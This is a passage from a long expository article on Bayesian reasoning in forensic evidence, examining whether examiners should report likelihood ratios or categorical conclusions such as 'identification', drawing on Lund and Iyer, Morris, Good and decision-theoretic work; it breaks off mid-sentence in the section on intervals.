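# Must a forensic expert report a personal likelihood ratio? Bayesian reasoning and the choice of reporting scale

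## What a forensic expert reports and what a juror does with it

Forensic examiners compare traces from a crime scene (a fingerprint, a spent cartridge case, a DNA profile) with samples from a known person or object, and report to police, lawyers and courts on whether the two have the same source. Some choose from a short list of conclusions, such as "identification", "inconclusive" or "exclusion". Others give a likelihood ratio, or LR, a number for how much more probable the findings are under one account of the trace than under a rival account. Since the 1970s many forensic statisticians have held that the logic of probability, and Bayes' rule in particular, makes the LR the proper form of report. Steven Lund and Hari Iyer, statisticians at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), disagree. In their view, Bayes' rule governs how the juror should reason but does not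 restrict the scale on which the examiner reports.

*The Influence of Validation Data on Logical and Scientific Interpretations* (Lund and Iyer, 2024) uses the example of a burglary. Investigators find a latent print, the mark left by the ridges of a fingertip, on the doorknob at the exit of the house. They take prints from a suspect, and an examiner compares these with the mark. The examiner might report "identification", or that her findings are 10,000 times more probable if the suspect left the mark than if someone else did.

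### Two kinds of scale

"Identification" is a categorical conclusion. Busey explains in *Calibrating Forensic Testimony Statements* that such conclusions are called categorical because their scale has a limited number of possible statements, whereas a likelihood ratio can in theory take infinitely many values.

The two reports also differ in subject. "Identification" is a statement about whose finger touched the doorknob, while the LR is a statement about how well each account of the print would explain the ridge detail the examiner saw. A workshop write-up by the FQSSG, a British group on fingerprint quality standards, describes how an examiner gets from an LR to an identification. In its example, the observations are about 185,000 times more likely if the mark and print share a source than if they don't. The examiner decides on an identification when she judges the LR high enough to do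 so safely, "bearing in mind some assumed other evidence". An identification therefore already includes an assumption about the rest of the case and a judgment about how sure the examiner needs to be.

Which scale a court hears depends mostly on the field. DNA laboratories mostly report LRs, while fingerprint, firearms and footwear examiners mostly report categories.

Practice varies even in DNA analysis. *Communicating Forensic Findings* (Koch, 2025) summarises a June 2024 NIST workshop at which a DNA analyst from the Kansas City police laboratory described American practice. Laboratories that have adopted probabilistic genotyping, software that separates mixtures of several people's DNA, tend to have adopted LRs with it. Others still work by hand and may state how rare the DNA profile is in the population.

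Most US laboratories report fingerprint comparisons as "identification", "inconclusive" or "exclusion", according to Coon and Busey (2025), in *Quantifying the strength of palmprint comparisons*. Examiners' own wording is similarly categorical. In *Mt. Everest—we are going to lose many*, Swofford, Cole and King (2021) describe a 2018 survey in which 247 fingerprint examiners supplied the sentence they write when two prints correspond. The researchers classed 241 of these sentences (98%) as categorical. Thirty respondents had described their own wording as probabilistic, but the researchers agreed with only four of them. Fewer than one in five of the people invited completed the survey, so the exact share is uncertain, but the sample would have to be very unrepresentative to miss a large group of examiners who report LRs.

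Firearms examiners commonly use a five-step scale: identification, three grades of inconclusive, and elimination (Morrison, 2025). *Probabilistic reporting in criminal cases in the United States* (Cole and Barno, 2020) cites a count by Bali and colleagues of simulated reports from proficiency tests in eight fields other than DNA and fingerprints. In that count, 96% of the firearms reports gave a categorical conclusion. Likelihood ratios appeared in 0.5% of all the reports, all of them about glass.

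Some scales fall between the two kinds. Document examiners have long used nine steps, with phrases like "probably wrote" between the middle and the ends. Those phrases are about who wrote the document. A replacement now in development keeps nine steps, but each step expresses how strongly the findings support one proposition over the other, which makes it a coarse LR in words. Koch reports similar changes among footwear examiners, whose new scale is not based on statistics, and among specialists who compare images. The European Network of Forensic Science Institutes has also published verbal equivalents for numerical LRs, so that an LR of 50 becomes "moderate" support and one of 5,000 becomes "strong" support. A report can therefore be limited to a few possible values and still be about the findings.

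### Bayes' rule in odds form

An LR is the probability of the findings if one proposition is true, divided by their probability if the rival proposition is true. Suppose the fingerprint examiner thinks she would see this much agreement in one comparison out of two when the print is the suspect's, and in one out of 20,000 when it is somebody else's. Her LR is 1/2 divided by 1/20,000, or 10,000.

Bayes' rule connects such a ratio with a person's beliefs before and after learning something. It is easiest to use with odds. A person's prior odds are how much more probable she holds one proposition than its rival before the new information, and her posterior odds are the same comparison afterwards. The rule is:

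posterior odds = prior odds × LR

The formula above follows from the definition of conditional probability. The probability of a proposition given the information equals the proposition's prior probability, times the probability of the information if the proposition is true, divided by the overall probability of the information. When we divide this equation for one proposition by the same equation for the other, the overall probability of the information cancels, which leaves the formula.

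With prior odds of 0.1 and an LR of 100, the posterior odds are 10. Counting cases shows why. Suppose that the suspect left the print in 100 of 1,100 cases and someone else left it in the other 1,000, so the prior odds are 0.1. If a certain finding occurs in 50% of the first group and 0.5% of the second, the LR is 100, and the finding turns up in 50 cases where the suspect left the print and 5 where he did not. Someone who learns of the finding and knows nothing else about the case should then hold odds of 10 to 1 that the suspect left the print, up from a probability of about 9% to about 91%.

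If she had started at odds of 1 to 10,000, the same LR would have taken her only to 1 to 100. A proposition can therefore have a large LR in its favour and still be very probably false. In England and Wales, the Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2026) asks experts to guard against this confusion, which lawyers call the prosecutor's fallacy. It supplies a paragraph for their reports explaining that the level of support does not by itself make one proposition more likely than the other.

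*The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony* (Cuellar, 2025) gives an example from a real case, with details altered. A murdered man's jacket was missing the pull tab of a zipper, and a year later police found a tab of the same type in the defendant's backyard. A witness said five million such tabs had been made for the state. Cuellar guesses that there were 500 million tabs of other types. A tab from the jacket was certain to be of the right type, and a random other tab had a chance of about 1 in 101, so the LR is 101. But if each of the 505 million tabs was equally likely to be the missing one, the prior odds were 1 to 505 million, and the posterior odds are 1 to 5 million.

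Those prior odds are extreme, since a juror would hardly treat a tab from a murder suspect's yard like any other tab in the state. The example also shows, though Cuellar only touches on this, that the LR depended heavily on the number of other tabs, which nobody in the case knew. If she had guessed 50 million other tabs, the LR would have dropped from 101 to 11, but the posterior odds would have stayed the same, because the guess also enters the prior odds and cancels out.

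### Whose probabilities?

Under Bayes' rule, if your prior odds are 0.1 and your likelihood ratio (LR) is 100, then your posterior odds must be 10. The rule doesn't supply the prior odds or the LR. Both sides of the forensic dispute largely agree that these rest on personal probabilities, which are one person's degrees of belief, and that another person with the same data may reasonably hold different ones. The laws of probability require only that a person's beliefs be consistent with one another, which statisticians call coherence, so a coherent person can still believe something absurd. Someone whose beliefs are not coherent would accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money.

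Lund and Iyer (2022) illustrate this in *Bayesian Reasoning and Evidence Communication* with a machine that has tossed a coin eight times, getting HHHHHTTT. They ask for the probability that the ninth toss lands heads.

Observer A was certain from the start that the machine is fair and its tosses are independent. She answers 1/2, and would have after any eight results. Observer B did not know how strongly the coin favours heads, and began by treating every chance of heads between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. From that starting point, Bayes' rule amounts to adding one to the number of heads and two to the number of tosses, so after five heads in eight tosses he answers 6/10, or 0.6.

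Observer C suspects that the machine drifts, so that each toss depends on the one before. She works with two unknown chances, one for heads after a head and one for heads after a tail, and starts by treating every value of each as equally plausible. The eighth toss was tails, so only the chance of heads after a tail matters for the ninth. Two of the recorded tosses followed a tail, and both came up tails. The first recorded toss was a head, but nobody recorded the toss before it. If that earlier toss was heads, C has no heads in two tries after a tail, and her estimate is 1/4. If it was tails, she has one head in three tries, and her estimate is 2/5.

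In Lund and Iyer's example, C considers the unseen toss equally likely to have been heads or tails, so they give the two estimates equal weight and get an average of 0.325. This is a slip, because the eight results are evidence about the unseen toss. Averaged over all the values of C's two chances, the recorded sequence has probability 1/126 if the unseen toss was heads and 1/360 if it was tails. Bayes' rule therefore changes the equal weights to 20/27 for heads and 7/27 for tails, and C's answer becomes about 0.29.

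The argument still holds after the correction. Three people have seen the same eight tosses, all of them obey the laws of probability, and they answer 0.5, 0.6 and 0.29. Eight tosses are very little data. After 8,000 tosses with 5,000 heads, B would answer 0.625, and so would almost anyone who also assumed independent tosses and started with an open mind about the coin. A would still answer 0.5. More data bring people's answers closer together when their starting assumptions allow them to learn, but forensic data are often limited.

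Since an LR is a ratio of two probabilities, it is personal in the same way. Lund and Iyer cite a book by Joseph Kadane and David Schum on the Sacco and Vanzetti murder case of 1920. In it, Kadane, Schum and another person who knew the case well each assessed LRs for the evidence and got different values. The same can happen in a laboratory, where analysts of DNA mixtures choose among several types of statistical model, some of which use only part of the information that others use.

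### Three claims about likelihood ratios

If probabilities are personal, then a sentence such as "Bayes' rule combines the prior odds with the LR" is incomplete until someone adds whose LR it is. Much of the dispute comes from running together three claims that this sentence can seem to support:

- A recipient (the juror, judge or lawyer who must weigh the report) must update with the recipient's own LR.
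- An expert must report an LR.
- An LR is the most useful thing an expert can report.

Recipients must use their own LR, which is close to a restatement of Bayes' rule. The juror never sees the ridge detail as the examiner sees it. She learns that the examiner made a certain report, so her LR has to concern that event. Suppose the examiner reports an LR of 10,000. The juror thinks an examiner would report a figure like this in 60% of cases where the print is the suspect's, and in 1% of cases where it is not, because people mislabel samples and misjudge prints. Her LR is then 60, so prior odds of 0.1 give her posterior odds of 6. Using the expert's 10,000 instead would have given her posterior odds of 1,000.

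Lund and Iyer call that substitution "deferential Bayes" or, in their 2022 paper, the hybrid equation. Their objection to it started the present dispute. Leading advocates of LR reporting agree with them on the principle. Gittelson and colleagues wrote in 2018 that a decision maker "must assign their own LR" and called this self-evident. Even so, published work often makes the substitution. Cuellar, for example, puts the expert's LR in the juror's equation, notes Lund and Iyer's objection, and keeps the equation for the purposes of the article.

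The claim that jurors must use their own LR does not support the claim that experts must report one, and if anything it counts against it. If jurors must use their own LR, a juror should not simply put the expert's number into her equation, as the argument for compulsory LR reporting assumes. The number is information for her to assess. So is the word "identification", since she can ask the same question about how often an examiner would say it in each case. Aitken and colleagues argued in 2018 that, under reasonable assumptions, the evaluation of evidence leads inevitably to the LR. Lund and Iyer reply that this shows the LR to be inevitable within one person's reasoning, which they never denied, but does not settle what one person has to tell another. They are neutral about the reporting scale, because a recipient can apply Bayes' rule to any report and the rule does not determine which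 kind the expert must give.

One could still defend compulsory LRs on other grounds, for instance that a court should not let an expert make assumptions about the rest of the case. That argument is about the division of labour in a trial, and it depends on premises that are not part of Bayes' rule.

Whether the LR is the most useful report is mainly a question of fact. The answer depends on how well examiners' reports on each scale separate prints that share a source from prints that do not, whether the stated numbers are well calibrated, and how jurors interpret them. It may differ between DNA and shoeprints. Lund and Iyer suggest that experts use whichever method has been shown to work best in cases like the one at hand, which could be an LR. Evidence that jurors misread LRs would count against their usefulness, and evidence that LRs lose less information than categories would count in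 their favour, but neither would change how a juror should apply Bayes' rule.

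## 1970s to 1991: two Bayesian results about evidence and other people's opinions

Both sides of the forensic dispute draw on older theory. Lund and Iyer take their account of the juror from work that began in the 1970s on how one person should learn from another person's opinion. Aitken and other advocates of LR reporting cite a theorem about measuring evidence, proved by the British statistician I. J. Good. A Bayesian can accept both results. The two sides disagree about what Good's theorem implies when one person examines the evidence and another decides the case.

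### An expert's opinion as data

Peter Morris developed his method in a 1971 Stanford doctoral dissertation and then published it in two articles. In the first, *Decision Analysis Expert Use* (Morris, 1974), he presented it as the first theory of using experts wholly consistent with personal probability. The recipient in Morris's setting is a decision maker who consults someone who knows more about an uncertain question.

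Valsecchi's 2008 survey, *Learning from Experts*, summarises the idea by comparing consulting an expert to running an experiment. The recipient does not know beforehand what the expert will say, and once she has spoken, her statement is data. Morris added in 1977 that the expert sees her stated probability as a reflection of what she knows, while the recipient sees it as a new fact to interpret.

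Suppose the recipient wants to know whether an event will happen, and the expert tells her that its probability is 80%. In Morris's method, she imagines that an honest clairvoyant has told her the event will happen, and estimates how likely the expert would be to say 80% in that case. She then does the same for the case where the event will not happen. She divides the first probability by the second to get her LR for the expert's statement, and multiplies her prior odds by it.

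All of these probabilities are the recipient's own, including those about the expert. Bruno de Finetti, a founder of the theory of personal probability, called such problems "subjective squared", meaning "our subjective judgment regarding the subjective judgment of others". The calculation does not use the figure of 80%. The figure only identifies which statement the expert made, so a code word would work just as well.

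The recipient uses the expert's past performance to estimate the two probabilities. For example, a weather forecaster has a record of 300 days, 100 of them rainy. She announced an 80% chance of rain before 40 of the rainy days and 10 of the 200 dry ones. A recipient who expects this pattern to continue gives the announcement a probability of 0.40 if it is going to rain and 0.05 if it is not, so the recipient's LR is 8. If her prior odds of rain were 1 to 2, as in the record, her posterior odds are 4 to 1, or a probability of 80%. A second recipient, who has her own unrelated information that makes rain less likely, starts at odds of 1 to 8 and ends at even odds.

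Someone who had never seen the record might think the announcement about as likely before a dry day as before a rainy one, and would then learn very little from it.

The two informed recipients trust the same record, but only the first ends up agreeing with the forecaster. Correcting an expert's numbers for past errors is therefore not always enough to justify adopting them. *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) describes the usual suggestion, which is to treat a forecaster's 30% as 20% if it rains on only 20% of the days when she says 30%. The forecaster with the 300-day record needs no correction, since it rained on 40 of the 50 days when she said 80%, but the second recipient should still not adopt her figure.

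Simon French concluded in *Calibration and the Expert Problem* (French, 1986) that calibration cannot usefully be defined independently of the decision maker. Valsecchi reports that Dennis Lindley had proposed a definition in 1982 under which an expert is calibrated for a particular recipient if that recipient would adopt the expert's probability as her own. The same expert can therefore be calibrated for one recipient and not for another.

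### What the recipient has to know about the expert

In principle, Morris's method requires the recipient to have a probability for everything the expert might say, under each proposition. *Modeling Expert Judgments for Bayesian Updating* (Genest and Schervish, 1985) considers a recipient who specifies only her own probability for the event and the average figure she expects the expert to state. If she wants a formula that will be consistent with Bayes' rule however she might later fill in the details, she has to change her probability in proportion to the difference between the expert's figure and that average. For example, she may start at 20%, expect the expert to say 25% on average, and choose to move by half the difference. She then stays at 20% if the expert says 25%, and moves up 20 points to 40% if the expert says 65%.

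In *Combining Expert Judgments*, Morris (1977) proved a simpler rule for a special case. When a calibrated expert gives probabilities for an unknown quantity on a continuous scale, the recipient should multiply them by her own prior probabilities and rescale the products so that they add up to one. This somewhat resembles deferential Bayes, because the recipient combines her own prior with a number that the expert supplied, and it gives some support to people who would have jurors use an expert's LR directly. But the rule applies only after the recipient has judged the expert to be calibrated, and the article offers a method for making that judgment.

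Multiplying can give a badly wrong answer when the two people share information. French's example, again in Valsecchi's survey, is a yes-man who always repeats the recipient's own opinion. Suppose she thinks an event is 80% probable and he says "80%". For a yes-or-no question, the multiplication rule gives weights of 0.8 × 0.8 for the event and 0.2 × 0.2 against it, so hearing her own view raises her probability to 94%. Morris's full method avoids this mistake. The yes-man would have said "80%" whether or not the event was going to happen, so her LR is 1 and her probability stays at 80%. A juror faces a milder version of this problem when the examiner already knew about a confession that the juror has also heard.

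Morris later derived a multiplication rule from axioms so that recipients would not have to assess complicated likelihoods. Robert Clemen objected in *Calibration and the Aggregation of Probabilities* (Clemen, 1986) that such a rule gives the recipient no way to express how much she believes her opinion and the expert's depend on each other. If she calibrates the expert properly, she again has to assess the likelihoods that Morris wanted to spare her.

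The Bayesian literature mostly assumes that experts say what they think, whereas economists have studied experts with something to gain. In a 1982 model by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, an expert knows the exact value of some quantity but wants a different decision from the one the recipient would prefer. According to Valsecchi, the expert's messages in equilibrium can convey only which of a limited number of ranges the value falls in. A precise number from a partisan expert would carry no more information than a category. A recipient who suspects partisanship can still use Morris's method, since her probabilities are about what the expert would say, for whatever reason. Past records help her less, though, if the expert had no stake in those earlier cases.

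The method matters for forensic reporting because it puts no condition on the form of the expert's statement. Lund and Iyer base their neutrality about the reporting scale on this. Morris's own experts stated probabilities for the quantity of interest itself, a kind of opinion that many forensic statisticians want examiners to avoid. An expert's stated probabilities can even contradict one another. In 1979, Lindley, Amos Tversky and Rex Brown considered how to handle such probabilities, and one of their two approaches was for a coherent observer to treat them as data and update on them.

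Some forms of report are still better than others. If the weather forecaster had said "wet" on both her 80% days and her 95% days, recipients would have lost a distinction that may have been useful. Morris described what people would have to do to be consistent, but he did not show that untrained people can do it.

### Good's theorem

Good asked how to measure the strength of a piece of evidence. He published the simplest form of his answer in 1989 and presented it to forensic scientists in a 1991 book chapter, which Lund and Iyer quote at length. Suppose a judge has heard some evidence and wants to know how strongly it counts for guilt. Let x be her probability of that evidence if the defendant is guilty, and y her probability of it if he is innocent.

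Good began with what he called a "critical assumption", that the value of the evidence depends only on x and y. The value is then some function f(x, y), and the problem is to find what kind of function it can be.

Now add an event that has nothing to do with the case. Somebody in another city throws a die and gets a six. Call the probability of this event t, which here is 1/6. Because the throw is irrelevant, its probability is t whether the defendant is guilty or innocent, and the evidence does not affect it either. The probability of the evidence and the six together is therefore tx if he is guilty and ty if he is innocent. Learning about the die should not change the value of the evidence, so

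f(tx, ty) = f(x, y)

This must be true for every t between 0 and 1, since one can always imagine a random device that produces an irrelevant event with probability t. If two pieces of evidence have the same x/y, the smaller pair of probabilities is the larger pair multiplied by some t, so f must give both the same value. Therefore f depends only on x/y, which is the LR.

The examiner in the burglary example had probabilities of 1/2 and 1/20,000. Including the six rolled on the die reduces them to 1/12 and 1/120,000, but their ratio is still 10,000. The difference between them would be a poor measure of the evidence, because the roll reduces it from about 0.5 to about 0.08.

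Good thought the first assumption was common sense, but it excludes some measures that philosophers had proposed, such as the increase in the probability of the hypothesis. Excluding that measure seems reasonable, because equal increases can require very different evidence. In an earlier survey, *Weight of Evidence* (Good, 1985), he compared a rise from 1/2 to 3/4 with a rise from 3/4 to 1. Both are increases of 1/4, but the first takes an LR of only 3, while the second takes evidence that could not occur if the hypothesis were false.

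The other assumption is that the added event is independent of the evidence and the proposition jointly. Lund and Iyer point out that independence from each of them separately is not enough. Suppose guilt and innocence start out equally probable, and a clerk tosses a fair coin. Someone who knows the truth then writes a note that reads "match" if the coin shows heads and the defendant is guilty, or if it shows tails and he is innocent, and "no match" otherwise. The note is independent of the coin, and neither one alone changes the probability of guilt. But heads and "match" together prove guilt, so the equation above fails if the coin is the evidence and the note is the added event.

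### From the ratio to a scale

The 1989 argument shows that the value of evidence is a function of the LR, but not which function. Good preferred the logarithm, which he called the weight of evidence, because the weights of separate pieces of evidence can be added together. If the pieces are not independent, the weight of the second has to take the first into account. At Bletchley Park, Turing and his colleagues measured weight in decibans, where 10 decibans correspond to an LR of 10 and 40 decibans to an LR of 10,000.

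Good illustrates this with a die that is either fair or loaded to give a six one time in three. A six is twice as probable with the loaded die, so each six adds about 3 decibans in favour of loading. Any other result has an LR of 4/5 and subtracts about 1 deciban. Four sixes in ten throws give a total of about 6 decibans, an LR of roughly 4.

Turing also found that such calculations can be checked, because the LR in favour of a false hypothesis should average exactly 1. If the die is fair, one throw gives an LR for loading of 2 with probability 1/6 and of 4/5 with probability 5/6, which averages to 1. Similarly, if an examiner compared enough pairs of prints from different people and the LRs for a common source averaged well above 1, the examiner would be overstating the evidence.

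The theorem doesn't require a logarithm, or even a fine scale. Suppose a laboratory calls evidence "weak" if the LR is below 100, "moderate" if it is between 100 and 10,000, and "strong" if it is higher. These labels depend only on x/y, so they satisfy f(tx, ty) = f(x, y). Excluding them requires a further condition, which Good had used in an earlier proof in 1968, that the prior probability and the value of the evidence must together determine the posterior probability. The three labels fail this condition because LRs of 200 and 5,000 are both "moderate" but lead to different posteriors from the same prior. If an examiner's "identification" rests partly on assumed other evidence, it isn't a function of x and y at all, so Good's first assumption already rules it out as a measure of evidence.

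It may still be a usable report. Good was asking how a rational person should measure evidence, but people can learn from a report that doesn't measure evidence that way.

### One judge or two people

In the 1991 chapter Good asked readers to imagine a trial before a single judge without a jury, to "avoid complicating the issue by discussing multisubjective probabilities". He called the case of several people's probabilities a worthwhile topic and referred readers elsewhere for it. The x and y in his theorem are therefore the judge's probabilities for whatever she has heard in court. If she has heard an expert's report, it is part of her evidence and she needs her own probabilities for it, as in Morris's method. Aitken and colleagues used the theorem against Lund and Iyer in 2018, applying it to a question that Good had set aside.

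In 1967 Good proved that you can expect to make a better decision if you obtain new information first. In 1974 he showed that someone else may not expect that information to improve your decision.

In his 1985 survey, Good called a summary of the evidence sufficient if it leaves the weight of evidence unchanged for every pair of hypotheses under consideration. He suggested this as a possible meaning of "the whole truth" in court, though he thought courts could ask only for an approximation. If the expert and the juror agree on all the relevant probabilities and are considering only two propositions, the expert's LR is a sufficient summary of her findings. Its logarithm is also sufficient, as is any code with a different symbol for each LR, but a short list of categories usually is not. This is an argument for fine scales, but it depends on the expert and the juror agreeing about the probabilities.

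Suppose an examiner would report an LR of 10,000 after seeing either of two patterns of ridge detail. She gives the first pattern a probability of 0.3 if the print is the suspect's and 0.00003 if it is not, and the second pattern probabilities of 0.2 and 0.00002. The probability that she reports 10,000 is then 0.5 if the print is the suspect's and 0.00005 if it is not, and the ratio of the two is again 10,000. A juror who shares these probabilities and hears only the reported number can therefore use it unchanged, but a juror who allows for laboratory errors, like the one in the burglary example whose own LR was 60, cannot.

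*The distribution of calibrated likelihood functions on the probability-likelihood Aitchison simplex* (2025) makes the same distinction mathematically. When the hypotheses completely fix the probabilities of the data, the weight of evidence automatically carries as much information about the odds as the data do, as Good had said. A ratio computed from a statistical model ought to have this property but may lack it. To check whether a laboratory's LRs have it, a recipient needs to see what the laboratory reported in cases where the answer was known. She needs the same information to use Morris's method.

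## 1987 to 2018: the case for reporting likelihood ratios and against stating conclusions

Good wrote about one judge weighing evidence for herself, but forensic scientists needed to know what an examiner should tell a court. In 1987 Ian Evett, a British forensic scientist, drew an answer from Bayes' rule. The court wants to know how probable it is that the suspect was at the scene. Evett wrote that the scientist should instead address questions such as how probable the evidence would be if the suspect had not been there. In 1998 he wrote, more strongly, that the scientist "must" address questions about the probability of the evidence if she is to help the court update its own probabilities. Lund and Iyer reprint the 1987 passage along with several later ones.

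Bernard Robertson and G. A. Vignaux applied the idea to paternity cases in the *New Zealand Law Journal* in 1992. They proposed that the expert tell the court that "my evidence multiplies the odds X times", however likely the court thinks it is from the other evidence that the defendant is the father. The court would then decide whether the resulting odds meet the standard of proof.

In a 2008 primer for lawyers, Colin Aitken and Franco Taroni called this the "normal division of labour in forensic fact-finding". They wrote that prior and posterior odds are matters for the judge and jury because they require subjective opinions, while the LR is a matter for the expert because it assesses the "objective probative value" of her evidence. Christophe Champod and Evett also argued for LR reports in 2009, but they stressed that probabilities are personal. If the LR is the expert's own degree of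 belief, the court needs some reason other than objectivity to take it from her.

### The division of labour

Set out in steps, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To decide rationally whether the suspect left the print, a person needs posterior odds and a view of how much worse one kind of mistake would be than the other.
2. Posterior odds depend on prior odds, and therefore on the other evidence in the case.
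3. Weighing the other evidence and comparing the harm of different mistakes are the court's job. The examiner has usually not heard the other evidence, and her training gives her no special authority on how bad a wrongful conviction is.
4. The examiner does have the knowledge to assess how probable her own findings are under each proposition.
5. She should therefore report the LR and leave the conclusion to the court.

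This is a good argument against stating conclusions but a weaker one for reporting the LR, because an examiner can leave the conclusion to the court in other ways. She could report a similarity score from a computer program, or describe the ridge detail and supply her test results. Choosing the LR over these requires a further claim about what helps courts most.

The LR can also depend on prior probabilities. Taroni, Bozza and colleagues (2016), in *Dismissal of the illusion of uncertainty*, point out that "someone else left the stain" can cover both strangers and relatives of the suspect, and the ratio then needs a weight for each possibility. Suppose that one stranger in a million shares a partial DNA profile with the suspect, but his brother would share it with probability 1/400. Against a stranger, the LR is a million. If there is a 1% chance that the culprit is the brother, given that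 it is not the suspect, the LR falls to about 38,000. With a 0.1% chance, it is about 290,000. The probability assigned to the brother depends on where he was that night, which is not a matter of genetics. The expert can avoid the problem by reporting one LR for a stranger and another for a brother, but then the court has to combine them.

### What an "identification" assumes

The write-up of a British workshop on fingerprints described an identification as resting partly on assumptions about other evidence. In *Analysing and exemplifying forensic conclusion criteria in terms of Bayesian decision theory*, Biedermann, Bozza and Taroni (2018) show how to work out what someone who states such a conclusion must be assuming.

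They assign a loss to each mistake and none to a correct decision. If an examiner identifies the suspect, her expected loss is the probability that someone else left the print, times the loss from a false identification. If she declines to identify him, it is the probability that he did leave it, times the loss from a missed identification. Identifying him has the smaller expected loss only if

posterior odds > loss from a false identification ÷ loss from a missed identification

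The quantity on the right is the loss ratio. Someone who thinks a false identification is 100 times worse than a missed one needs posterior odds above 100.

Some courts already use thresholds that can be read this way. Swiss practice treats paternity as practically proven at a probability of 0.998, starting from even prior odds. That means posterior odds of 499, so a court applying the threshold acts as if wrongly declaring a man the father were up to 499 times worse than wrongly declaring that he is not. A New York rule creates a presumption of paternity at 95%, which implies a ratio of only 19. The two errors harm different people, so someone else has to compare the losses, which is one reason to leave the comparison to a court.

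A Californian case from 2000 shows why the prior odds matter too. A DNA test gave a probability of paternity of 0.9992, but the court found that the man was not the father because he had convincing evidence that he had not met the mother in the relevant period. If the laboratory assumed even prior odds, its LR was about 1,249. A court that accepted this LR but put the prior odds at 1 to 5,000 after hearing the man's evidence would have reached posterior odds of paternity of about 1 to 4, and so could have rejected the laboratory's conclusion without disputing its LR.

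The same inequality gives the threshold that an examiner's prior odds must exceed for an identification to be rational. The table uses Biedermann and colleagues' example LRs of 1,000 for handwriting and a billion for DNA, and the LR of 10,000 from the burglary.

| A false identification is worse than a missed one by a factor of | Handwriting, LR 1,000 | Fingerprint, LR 10,000 | DNA, LR 1 billion |
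|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 1,000 | 1 to 10,000 | 1 to 1 billion |
| 100 | 1 to 10 | 1 to 100 | 1 to 10 million |
| 1,000 | even | 1 to 10 | 1 to 1 million |
| 100,000 | 100 to 1 | 10 to 1 | 1 to 10,000 |

A fingerprint examiner who thinks a false identification is 1,000 times worse than a missed one can justify an identification only if her prior odds that the suspect left the print are above 1 to 10. If she thinks it is 100,000 times worse, she must believe that the suspect probably left the print before she looks at it. The court cannot learn from the word "identification" which of these beliefs she holds. DNA analysts, unlike fingerprint examiners, mostly avoid stating conclusions, although theirs would require much milder assumptions. Even at prior odds of 1 to a million, the posterior odds are 1,000 to 1, about twice what a Swiss court needs to declare a man the father.

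Allowing "inconclusive" as a third option adds another assumption. Biedermann, Bozza and colleagues (2019), in *Are Inconclusive Decisions in Forensic Science as Deficient as They Are Said to Be?*, use decision theory to defend "inconclusive" against the charge that it gives courts no useful direction. Suppose a false identification carries a loss of 1,000 units, a false exclusion 100, and an inconclusive report 5 whatever the truth is. If the examiner could only identify or exclude, she should identify at any probability above about 91%. With "inconclusive" available, she should identify only above 99.5%, exclude only below 5%, and report "inconclusive" in between. Her threshold for identification depends heavily on how much she thinks an unhelpful report harms the police and the court.

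Practitioners increasingly call identification a "decision". In *L'individualizzazione come decisione*, Biedermann, Bozza and Taroni regard this as "a mere change of label", because professional bodies have adopted the word without adopting decision theory, which would require examiners to state their prior probabilities and losses.

The analysis explicitly sets a standard of rationality and does not describe how examiners actually reason. It shows what a rational person must believe in order to make an identification, but it does not forbid making one. The conclusion that examiners should not make identifications also requires the claim that the court, not the examiner, should set the priors and losses.

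### A juror who does not take the conclusion at face value

Lund and Iyer accept that the examiner does not know the other evidence and has no special expertise in the consequences of mistakes. They reply that this is a stronger reason to ban categorical conclusions if jurors believe whatever the expert says, since a rational juror would assess the word "identification" for herself, like any other report.

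Suppose an examiner reports an identification whenever her posterior odds exceed 1,000. When she knows nothing else about a case, she assumes prior odds of 1 to 10, so she needs an LR above 10,000. In tests, she reaches that level in half of mated comparisons (where the prints share a source) and in 1 in 40,000 non-mated ones. A juror who trusts this record can assign an LR of 20,000 to her report of an identification.

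The juror doesn't need to share the examiner's prior odds or view of the costs, which only determine where the cut-off lies. If the juror has heard strong evidence that the suspect was abroad, and holds prior odds of 1 to a million, her posterior odds are 1 to 50 and she will not accept that he left the print. So far the reply works, because the examiner has stated a conclusion without taking the decision away from the juror.

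It works less well if the examiner's assumptions change from case to case. Suppose the police tell her that the suspect has confessed, and she raises her prior odds from 1:10 to 10:1. An LR of 100 is then enough for an identification. If her LR reaches 100 in 80% of mated comparisons and 1 in 1,000 non-mated ones, her "identification" has an LR of only 800. A juror who still uses 20,000 overstates the evidence by a factor of 25, and the excess comes from a confession that the juror may already have counted in his prior odds. To avoid this, he would have to know what the examiner had been told and how it changed her threshold.

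A laboratory can prevent the problem by keeping such information from examiners or by fixing the threshold in advance. An examiner who reports an LR has no threshold to move, but news of a confession could still influence how she judges the ridge detail.

The reply also depends on jurors being as careful as Lund and Iyer's rational recipient. Lund and Iyer cite a 2011 warning from the Law Commission of England and Wales that recipients may defer to an expert. For a juror who defers, the choice of scale matters a great deal. If she accepts an "identification", the examiner has decided the question of source. But if she starts from odds of 1 to a million and accepts an LR of 10,000, she ends at 1 to 100 and still doubts that the print is the defendant's. Reporting an LR then leaves the question of source to the court, even though she has misused Bayes' rule by adopting someone else's ratio.

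That protection disappears if she mistakes the LR for the odds that the suspect left the print, and Lund and Iyer report that many laypeople make this mistake. The division-of-labour argument therefore depends partly on how real jurors behave, which cannot be derived from Bayes' rule.

Some supporters of the argument have encouraged deference to the expert. Biedermann and colleagues suggest that a handwriting expert with an LR of 1,000 tell the recipient that, whatever the odds on the other evidence, "my findings multiply those odds by one thousand". In their model report, the expert also explains, usefully, that the recipient must compare the resulting odds with her own loss ratio. But the report does not allow for her giving the expert's findings a different weight.

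### The dispute over intervals

In 2016 and 2017 *Science & Justice* ran a special issue on whether jurors who are given a likelihood ratio should also be told how precise it is. Marjan Sjerps's slides from a May 2016 discussion at NIST, *Intervals for LRs panel*, list three questions for anyone who proposes an interval: what quantity it is an interval for, how a decision maker could use it coherently, and whether presenting it does any harm.

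Suppose that a trace and a suspect share some characteristic, and that one person in a sample of 100 has it. The obvious estimate of its frequency is 1%, which gives an LR of 100. But the sample is small, and a standard 95% confidence interval for the frequency runs from about 0.025% to 5.4%, which corresponds to LRs from about 4,000 down to about 18. An expert who reports only "100" seems to be hiding this uncertainty.

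The subjectivists answer that the frequency has a range of plausible values but the LR does not. The frequency is a fact about the population that the expert doesn't know. Her probability that a random person would have the characteristic is an average over the frequencies she considers possible, so it already takes her uncertainty into account. If she thinks 1% and 3% equally plausible, that probability is 2% and her LR is 50.

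Slooten and Berger (2017), in *Response paper to "The likelihood of encapsulating all uncertainty"*, give a formula for doing this. An expert who starts by treating all frequencies as equally plausible, and then finds *m* people with the characteristic and *n* without it, should report

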